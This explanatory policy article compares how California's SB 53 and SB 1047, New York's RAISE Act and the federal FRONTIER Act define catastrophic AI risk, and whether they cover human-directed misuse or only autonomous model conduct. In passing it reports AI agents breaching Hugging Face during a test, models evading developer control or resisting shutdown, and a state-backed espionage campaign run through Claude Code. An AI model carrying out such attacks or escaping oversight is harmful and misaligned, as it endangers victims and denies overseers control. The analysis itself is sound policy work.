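# Should legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk cover human-directed misuse, or only what models do on their own?

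## What does a definition of catastrophic risk do in an AI law?

AI safety laws put duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. In California's 2025 law and a bipartisan bill now before the US Congress, the main duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk." Both define it as the risk that a model will contribute to very large harm in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. People disagree about which ways the list should include.

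A person who wants to black out a city could use an AI model to break into the power utility's network. A model could also break in without being asked. Should the same law cover both attacks? The same hospitals lose power either way, but the person's attack is already a crime with an obvious culprit. No person directed the model's attack, though a company built the model.

The person's attack is human-directed misuse, meaning harm that someone intentionally uses a model to cause. The attack nobody asked for is autonomous conduct, meaning harmful action that a model takes without meaningful human oversight, whether or not a person set the original goal. The two terms can overlap when a person did set the goal, which causes a good deal of trouble.

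Congress may soon have to choose a definition. Democrats take control in January 2027, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported growing pressure on them to act after frontier models carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. President Trump has so far preferred to let the industry police itself.

### The four parts of a definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and later drafters have borrowed heavily from it. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The act's definition of catastrophic risk has four parts: a harm threshold, a causal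 link, a list of routes and a set of exclusions.

To meet the harm threshold, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. Legislators chose these numbers, and an earlier text of the same bill, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The single-incident requirement also limits what the definition covers. A model that helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal more than $1 billion in small sums would probably fall outside it.

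The duties can begin before anyone dies, because the statute concerns a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm. If it required the harm itself, the law would not have applied to anything so far. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), noted in November that the incidents leading AI companies had disclosed involved neither damage above $1 billion nor widespread deaths.

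The causal test is whether the developer's building, storing, using or deploying of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. A contribution need not be the main cause, so the definition can cover harm involving an intervening actor, a person whose free choice comes between the developer's conduct and the harm and can limit the developer's legal responsibility. Before its amendment, New York's RAISE Act required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, described as a narrower standard. It is easier to show that a model contributed to a stranger's crime than that the crime was the probable result of releasing the model.

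The definition also lists routes to the harm, and the grid attack is hard to fit into them. California lists three: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear); a cyberattack or certain serious crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight; and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. Evasion is close to what the wider debate calls loss of control, in which a model acts outside the control of its developer or user and they cannot readily restore it, though laws define that term differently or not at all. The weapons route presupposes a person who wants help, while the cyberattack route presupposes that no person is supervising the model.

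California's AI safety law, as worded, covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a person steers the model closely may fall outside the definition. Commentators can easily miss this condition. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from Brookings, gives the use of a model to orchestrate attacks on power grids as an example of the risks the law addresses, which is true only when the condition is met.

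The exclusions cover information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information is a rough test of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available. If a textbook offers the same help, the model's answer does not count. This exclusion applies mostly to misuse, because it concerns what a model tells people and has little to do with what a model does by itself.

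### What depends on it

Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute defines as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". For these risks, the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and describes its use of outside assessors. If the definition of catastrophic risk omits a way that AI could cause catastrophe, the statute doesn't require a threshold, safeguard or published plan for it. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months.

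Incident reporting depends only partly on the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident, which the statute defines separately, to the authorities within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The definitions of two kinds of incident use the term catastrophic risk: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model's deception of its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Two other kinds, loss of control and unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), are defined without the term, but California counts them only if they result in death or bodily injury. A grid attack could therefore be reportable as one kind of incident but not as another.

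The definition would determine far more in the proposed federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) closely follows California's definition but adds cyber weapons to the weapons route. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the test would weigh every anticipated benefit against only the listed kinds of harm.

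The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, and a developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If Congress left a route to catastrophe out of the definition, the Secretary could not use this power against it, however imminent the danger.

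Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, depends on the same term. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. That may change. Broadband Breakfast, in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), reported that a new summary from Trahan, dated 19 November, would keep state laws with stronger protections, but that no bill text had followed.

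If a law leaves the term undefined, officials may struggle to settle what it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposed framework for governing frontier AI because its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on "severe risk", which it does not define. The institute cited a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials had not settled which incidents were "critical" enough to report.

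### Five steps from direction to autonomy

Misuse and autonomous conduct look like opposites in the two versions of the grid attack because those versions are the ends of a range. In the cases between them, a person hands over more or less of the work to the model.

| What the model does | In the grid attack | Does a person intend the harm? | Does a person oversee the conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
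| Answers questions | Explains how a utility's control systems work | Yes | Yes |
| Writes tools for a person | Produces malicious code that the attacker runs | Yes | Yes |
| Carries out most of the operation while a person approves key steps | Finds a way in and moves through the network, pausing before it cuts the power | Yes | At a few points |
| Pursues a goal given once | Receives one instruction and works alone until the power fails | Depends on the goal | No |
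| Acts against or without instructions | Attacks the grid in the course of an unrelated job | No | No |

A simple division into misuse and autonomy wrongly treats intention and oversight as one question. The answers in the two right-hand columns match at the top and bottom of the table but differ in between.

Suppose the attacker approves six decisions in an operation of several thousand actions. He clearly intends the harm, but it is unclear whether he exercises "meaningful" oversight, because California's statute does not define the word. Now suppose he types one instruction and goes to bed. He still intends the harm, so this is misuse, but nobody is watching the model, so it is also autonomous conduct. A law limited to either category could cover the case, and under either law a developer could argue that the case belonged to the other category. If the single instruction was innocent,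 such as to test the defences of one substation, and the model cut power to the whole region, the utility would see much the same conduct, but nobody would have intended the harm.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to press accounts cited by Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". "Unprompted" is a poor description of the breach because people had told the models to hack as part of a test, and "misuse" is no better unless someone intended the harm to Hugging Face. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill covers only incidents "outside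 of red-teaming or other structured testing" (in red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses), so it may not cover the Hugging Face breach.

A developer has to assess a model before release, when there is no attack to classify as human-directed or the model's own. It can measure the model's skill at breaking into networks, but that skill would be equally useful in either kind of attack. The distinction matters later, when the developer chooses safeguards. Monitoring users helps against criminals, while keeping a model within its instructions helps against attacks that no one ordered.

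### Three ways of sorting the risks

Researchers have questioned the two-way division for years. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe distinguished accidents, misuse and structural risks. An accident occurs when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse occurs when a person uses it to cause harm. They argued that thinking in terms of accidents and misuse focuses attention on the last step in a causal chain. Structural risks arise earlier in that chain, from the way a technology changes the incentives and pressures on people and states.

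*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) names four sources of risk: malicious use, competitive races between developers or states, failures inside organisations, and rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control. It lists races and organisational failures as separate sources, though either could lead a company to release a model that criminals exploit or that its makers cannot control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by experts led by Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions.

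California's legislature drew on similar vocabulary in its findings for SB 53, which describe catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The law's definition has no separate category for structural and systemic risks. Adding one would be hard because the harm threshold requires a single incident, and mass unemployment or an arms race does not arise from one.

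### Three positions

Lawmakers could limit the definition to autonomous behaviour. Supporters of this option argue that criminal law already deals with people who attack power grids, and that developers should answer for what their models do, not for what their customers choose to do. Lawmakers could instead limit the definition to misuse. Supporters of that option argue that evaluators can test whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, while loss of control is too vague to regulate. The Institute for Security and Technology found that cyber and CBRN capabilities also lack agreed evaluation methods, which somewhat weakens this argument. Lawmakers could also cover both, because the victims are the same and both risks involve many of the same capabilities.

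Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that a law is likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. This principle is relevant to all three positions but endorses none of them. The developer will often be the actor best placed to prevent an attack that a model carries out unasked. When a person directs the attack, other candidates include the police, the utility and the company that runs the service through which the attacker reached the model. This is a reason to write different duties for the two routes, but it does not show that the law should exclude either.

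Most real legal texts cover both human-directed misuse and what models do on their own. According to Baker Botts, the draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress would let a court halt a model over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report models' attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, as well as capabilities for cyberattacks and weapons threats, according to the announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Another federal bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, covers a wider range of risks, including loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries and the erosion of civil liberties.

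Few bills cover only misuse or only autonomy. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leans towards autonomy. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closest to covering only misuse. MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that the bill would have the National Security Agency review models before release for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Even this bill is not strictly limited to misuse, because a model that can help someone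 carry out a serious cyberattack may also be able to carry one out without being asked.

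## Which harms do the California, New York and Illinois laws cover?

California's SB 53 covers expert-level help with a weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if nobody meaningfully supervises the model. Legislators made this distinction late, as a July 2025 draft covered any model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered attacks on critical infrastructure whether or not a person was directing them. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered weapons, and also crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

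### California's three routes

AGORA's copy of SB 53 as enacted and Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section give the same definition. The weapons item covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. Assistance requires someone to assist, so this item assumes a person is involved, though not necessarily a malicious one. The wording would cover a terrorist, but also a state laboratory that built a weapon with a model's help and then released it by accident. It fits poorly if a model designed a pathogen and ordered the materials on its own initiative, because the model would be assisting nobody. A developer worried about that case would have to rely on one of the other two items. The statute does not define "expert-level". The phrase seems to describe the quality of the help rather than the recipient's skill, so a novice with an expert's guidance would count.

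For the item on attacks and crimes to apply, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The item can apply with or without a human wrongdoer, but any wrongdoer must have left the model to work alone. The wording doesn't require the supervisor to be the wrongdoer, so a company whose staff were properly watching an agent when it went wrong could argue that the harm fell outside this item.

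The short list of crimes leaves out arson, kidnapping and the physical destruction of property, so a model that wrecked a chemical plant by misdirecting its robots would count only if the conduct amounted to a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. The statute does not define "cyberattack". It also gives no guidance on state of mind, which is a problem because murder depends on what the killer intended. A June 2024 draft of SB 1047, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), dealt with this by treating the conduct as if a human had done it "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 also treats the conduct as if a human had done it but does not specify a mental state, so whoever applies the law must decide what that human was thinking.

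The control item covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It does not require a human wrongdoer, a crime or a lack of supervision, though a wrongdoer may be involved. On a plain reading, evading either the developer or the user is enough, so a model that evaded its developer's controls while obeying a criminal customer could count. It is less clear whether the item applies when a thief copies the model's weights and runs them at home, because the thief, not the model, evaded the developer's control.

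The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to this item while the bill was before the Assembly. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September version, the association called evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk. It feared that companies would be investigated over what a model might enable rather than what it had done. But this concern applies to every route in the definition, because the statute covers foreseeable risk, and developers cannot wait for a nerve gas attack or an escape to happen before they act. The association's complaint about missing technical criteria is stronger, since the statute does not explain what counts as evading control.

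### What California excludes

Even when a harm fits one of the three routes, the statute excludes risks that come from three sources.

#### Publicly accessible information

The wording of the exclusion for public information has changed a good deal since 2024.

An early version of SB 1047 used a general test of uplift. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a model had a "hazardous capability" if it could be used to enable a listed harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to such a model. The test applied to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. By the time both houses passed the bill, an exclusion for information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from other sources had replaced this test.

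SB 53 dropped SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person and added the requirement that the public version be in "a substantially similar form". The first change narrows the law's coverage, and the second widens it. If a method for making a toxin appears only in an obscure specialist journal, an ordinary person might never find it. SB 1047 would probably have covered a model's version of that method, but SB 53 may not, because the article is public. If a model instead assembles the method from public fragments in forty papers, SB 53 should cover it, because no public source contains the method in a substantially similar form.

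*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, supports that reading. The committee wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can synthesise the information and guide the user through manufacture. It linked the definition to advice from the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. The group had told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that models add to what earlier technologies already posed.

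SB 53 also closed a loophole in SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information. That exclusion applied if the information was available from any source other than a "covered model", a term limited to models above certain thresholds of computing power and cost. A developer could have claimed the exclusion by pointing to a smaller model that gave the same answer. Under SB 53, the other source cannot be a foundation model of any size.

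The exclusion covers only information. If a model breaks into a network using a method found in every security textbook, the exclusion does not apply, because the harm comes from what the model did. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers computer code, because a model can give code to a person or run it itself.

#### Federal activity, other software and share prices

SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a US military unit lawfully used a model to disable an enemy's power grid, the risk would not count, even though people intended and directed the harm. The exclusion does not cover state agencies, foreign governments or unlawful federal operations. It probably matters most when a federal agency lets a model work unsupervised, because the definition already leaves out cyber operations under close human supervision.

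The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". For example, if a hospital's software uses a frontier model to draft letters and a separate program to calculate doses, a death caused by an error in the dosing program would be excluded. The exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, and it seems to be there for reassurance.

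According to the committee's September analysis, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. A cyberattack that cut a company's market value by $5 billion and did $200 million of damage to its systems would therefore fall short of the $1 billion threshold.

### SB 1047 covered people who direct attacks

SB 1047, which the Assembly passed on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, defined "critical harm" as any of several harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the cyberattack item covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. It applies whether the model is "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack.

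Those two verbs cover most of the range between autonomy and misuse. A model that attacks a power grid is conducting an attack, whether it acts alone or a criminal approves every step. A model that tells a person exactly what to type is providing precise instructions. The answer is less clear if a model writes malicious code and a person runs it. The model has arguably neither conducted the attack nor given instructions for it, although a court could well treat the code itself as precise instructions.

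The broader June 2024 draft covered damage from "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" without specifying the model's role, so more kinds of help might have counted. The final wording still covered human-directed attacks but narrowed the kind of help that counted. It also kept the limit to critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. A ruinous attack on a film studio would have had to qualify under another part of the definition.

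The bill's other items were also broad. One covered the creation or use of a CBRN weapon resulting in mass casualties, and it did not require the model's help to be expert-level. Another covered conduct under "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had committed it. "Limited" is easier to satisfy than SB 53's "no meaningful", since a model under real but thin supervision would meet the first standard and perhaps not the second. The last item covered other grave harms of comparable severity. It could therefore include harms that arose in ways the drafters had not foreseen, but it left developers unsure what they had to assess.

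SB 1047 did not list evasion of control as a critical harm, though an escaped model's later actions, such as attacking infrastructure or committing a serious crime, could count as one. The bill's definition of a reportable safety incident did include the escape of a model's weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested.

In the passages of Newsom's veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. He did not object there to the bill's coverage of attacks that people direct.

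### How the oversight condition reached cyberattacks

An earlier version of SB 53 did not apply the human-oversight condition to cyberattacks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the bill's text of 8 July 2025, which listed four "dangerous capabilities". One was the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Another covered extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies, and it was the only one that required "limited human intervention".

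By 5 September the drafters had merged the two items, listing cyberattacks with murder, assault, extortion and theft and applying the condition of no meaningful oversight to them all. They had also removed the words "assist in". The July text had expressly covered a model that helped a person carry out a cyberattack, but the new text covered it only if the model's own conduct met that condition.

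The drafters also narrowed the definition in other ways during the same period. They replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so more kinds of human involvement could take a crime outside the law. They replaced the general reference to serious or violent felonies, which in California include arson and kidnapping, with murder and assault. The harm had to arise from a single incident, whereas the July text had also accepted a single "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have covered a long campaign of automated fraud. However, the drafters also halved the casualty threshold, which broadened the definition.

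Legislators probably added the condition in September. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists three amended versions between 8 July and the bill's enrolment on 17 September, dated 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The committee's summary of the amendments it proposed in July covers capability thresholds, revenue, shutdown, urgent reports, public summaries, audits and enforcement, but mentions no change to the cyberattack item. In September the committee listed the merging of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" among the changes made since its earlier vote. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the start of the second hearing that the bill had changed substantially on the Assembly floor, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

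According to the committee's September analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it in several ways, including its definitions, "to address opposition concerns", but no reason specific to cyberattacks is on record. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the September amendments without explaining the change.

Press reports name several people and organisations involved in the bill but do not connect any of them to this item. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic assisted on technical matters, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, talked with the trade group TechNet, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. TechNet and two other business groups wrote to legislators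 about the 5 September text to complain about trade secrets, whistleblower rules, penalties and the focus on large companies, but the extracts that the committee printed do not mention cyberattacks.

The committee's commentary makes it less likely that the drafters deliberately dropped human-directed attacks. In the same September analysis that sets out the new wording, the committee warned that malicious groups, including state-sponsored ones, could use models to attack power grids. It justified the definition partly on the ground that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, while a model can now write the malicious code. That reasoning is about models helping people, yet the definition covers cyberattacks only when no person meaningfully supervises them. The drafters may have combined two similar items to shorten the definition and applied the stricter condition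 to both, but nothing on the public record confirms this.

Some narrowing was defensible, because almost any model that writes good code can "assist in a cyberattack", and the July text required expert-level assistance for weapons but not for cyberattacks. Developers could have complained that the item covered every frontier model. But the harm threshold and the requirement of a foreseeable and material risk already limited it, and the drafters had better ways to narrow it further. They could have borrowed "precise instructions" from SB 1047, or "expert-level" from the weapons item a line above. Either phrase would have excluded trivial help and still covered serious help to criminals.

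SB 53's narrower definition is also hard to justify by the burden on developers. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required a shutdown capability and yearly audits. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans, follow them and report incidents. A wide definition would therefore burden a company much less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047.

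California has no regular procedure for revisiting the choice. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk", so any change to the cyberattack item would have to come from legislators acting on their own initiative.

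### New York's act as first passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in draft. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text before its 2026 amendment and gives the date of enactment as 19 December 2025. Like SB 1047, the act used the term "critical harm". The harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, and the act listed only two ways it could come about.

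New York's weapons provision covered "the creation or use" of a CBRN weapon. This wording did not depend on assistance, so it covered both a person who built a weapon with a model's help and a model that built one by itself. California's wording fits only the first case well. New York also did not require expert-level help or exclude publicly accessible information. A developer could still have argued that a model that only repeated a textbook had not "materially enabled" the harm, but the outcome would have depended on the facts.

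The other route was conduct by a model, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had committed it. New York did not list cyberattacks separately, but a serious cyberattack by a model acting without such intervention would normally be covered because it would involve a crime of this kind. This route also covered arson, kidnapping and many other crimes that California leaves out.

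New York's phrase mentions only intervention, while California's also mentions oversight and supervision. The difference could matter if a criminal orders a model to break into a water company and then only watches. He arguably oversees the attack, which may take it outside California's definition. The attack may still count in New York because he did not intervene after giving the order, though the act did not settle whether the order itself is an intervention.

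The New York text might also have reached misuse through its autonomy item, because the crimes it covered included "the solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime, words that SB 1047 had also used. When a model answers a hacker's question, nobody approves the answer before it goes out, so one could argue that the model has aided a crime without human intervention. On that reading, the autonomy item would cover nearly all serious misuse. One could reply that the hacker's question is itself the intervention. That reply seems better to me in ordinary cases, because otherwise the condition that there be no human intervention would exclude very little, but the text does not rule out the first reading.

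This version required developers to test for evasion of control, misuse and modification if these could increase the risk of critical harm, but it did not list evasion as one of the routes to critical harm. The act thus treated evasion as a cause of other harms, much as SB 1047 had. Another clause limited a developer's responsibility for harm that another person inflicts, which mainly affects liability.

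### The 2026 texts in New York and Illinois

New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026, and law firms disagree about whether its item on evading control covers evasion only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, needs to be checked on the same point.

California's statute suggests a possible source of the confusion. There, the phrase about increased catastrophic risk appears in the definition of a critical safety incident and qualifies only one kind of incident, a model's use of deception against its developer. The control item in California's definition of catastrophic risk has no such condition, and adding one would make the definition circular. If New York and Illinois followed California's structure, the condition belongs to their reporting rules and does not limit the control item.

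That is an inference from California's drafting, and the only way to settle it is to read the enacted text in each state. The definitions in the amended New York act and SB 315 are not confirmed here, so the table has no row for either.

| Text | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack that a person closely directs | Attack or crime by an unsupervised model | Evading control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Covered: creation or use | Covered for critical infrastructure, if the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions | Covered, even with limited human oversight | Not listed, though resulting harm could count |
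| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | Covered: expert-level assistance | Covered | Covered: any cyberattack, plus extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies | Covered |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | Covered: expert-level assistance | Not covered if the human oversight is meaningful | Covered: cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion and theft | Covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Covered: creation or use | Not covered if the human intervention is meaningful | Covered: crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Not listed, but developers had to test for it |

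## Is a cyberattack covered when a person directs it?

California's SB 53 probably does not cover a cyberattack if the person directing it supervises the model closely. The statute covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision," a condition it does not apply to help with weapons. It does not explain this wording, so when a person supervises only part of an attack, the result depends on how a court or agency reads the phrase.

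### No official interpretation

As of late November 2026, no agency or court is known to have interpreted the phrase. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the incident reports, but its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, refers readers to the bill text and offers no guidance on oversight. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited public comments until June 2026, but only on the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

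At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He could have reached that conclusion without deciding anything about human oversight, because nobody had reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The Institute for Law & AI called it far from clear whether the breach was reportable, and noted that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm.

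California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) and *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) describe claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53, so the court may never need to interpret the phrase.

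Commentators have mostly repeated or shortened the statute's wording. The law firm Goodwin repeated it in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, summarised the item as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks", and an online guide, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, shortened it to "autonomous crime". These summaries suggest that readers take the item to be about models acting alone. They don't make clear whether it covers a model that works alone for three hours, waits for a person's approval and then works alone for three more.

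### Whose oversight counts

The statute does not specify whose oversight counts in a cyberattack. The item on evading control names the "frontier developer or user", so the drafters named particular people when they wanted to. Their silence here suggests that any human's oversight is enough, including the attacker's. On this reading, the cyberattack item does not cover an attack in which a criminal closely supervises the model.

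Read literally, "any human" would include the victim. An engineer at the utility who notices the intrusion and cuts the connection has intervened, and it would be absurd if that exempted the attack from the law. A sensible court would count only people who direct the model or can stop it because they control it.

A court could instead count only oversight meant to prevent harm. Policymakers usually treat human oversight of AI as a safeguard, and a criminal who watches a model to make sure it succeeds doesn't provide one. Another California bill, SB 833, used "oversight" in this sense. It would have required state agencies that used AI to run critical infrastructure to set up a human oversight mechanism, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it in July 2025. If SB 53 used the word in the same way, it would cover even a closely directed attack, because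 nobody would have supervised the model to protect the public.

That reading would close the gap, and it fits the legislature's stated concern about hostile groups attacking power grids. But "intervention" and "supervision" are neutral words that can describe what criminals do too. The drafters had also just deleted "assist in" from the cyberattack item, so a court would have to accept that they still meant to cover human attackers after removing the words that most plainly did so.

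On the third reading, only the developer's oversight counts. Developers' staff can't watch every customer's session as it happens, so nearly every attack by a customer would be covered. The text gives this reading little support, since the item does not mention the developer. The reading also would not fix an odd result in internal testing, where a company that watched its agents constantly could argue that an attack by them fell outside the item, while a company that didn't watch them could not. According to CBS News, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had assured the public that its tests ran under constant oversight. The control item might still apply whether or not a company kept watch.

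OpenAI has said that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", the Los Angeles Times reported. SB 53's test is different because it concerns supervision, and a model can do something nobody ordered while its supervisor is watching.

### How much oversight is "meaningful"

The word "no" applies to all three nouns, so any one of meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision is enough to take an attack outside the item. "Meaningful" must exclude something, most obviously supervision in name only. A workable test would be whether the person knew what the model was about to do, could stop it and actually made a decision.

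A person can meet one of those conditions but not another. An operator who approves 400 requests an hour without reading them can stop the model but does not know what it is doing. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for failing to address operational fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The criticism concerns legitimate supervisors, but fatigue affects criminals too. Approvals given without thought probably should not count as meaningful.

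Does choosing the target count as human oversight, supervision or intervention? Almost every criminal who uses a model will do at least that much. It is arguably the most important human decision in the attack, because it determines who is hurt. But people oversee and supervise work while it is going on, and they intervene in something that has already started. If naming a target in the first message were enough, the item would cover little except attacks that nobody had requested.

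The legislative record also suggests that the first instruction does not count as oversight. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) justified the definition by citing frontier models' ability to operate with "minimal or no human prompting". If the legislature was worried about models that need minimal prompting, it presumably expected some of the covered crimes to begin with a prompt. So an attacker who names the target and leaves has probably not supplied meaningful oversight, but one who comes back halfway through to choose the next target probably has.

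### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

A 2025 espionage campaign shows how hard the middle cases are. Anthropic detected it in mid-September, about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic named GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and, in a shorter summary, judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

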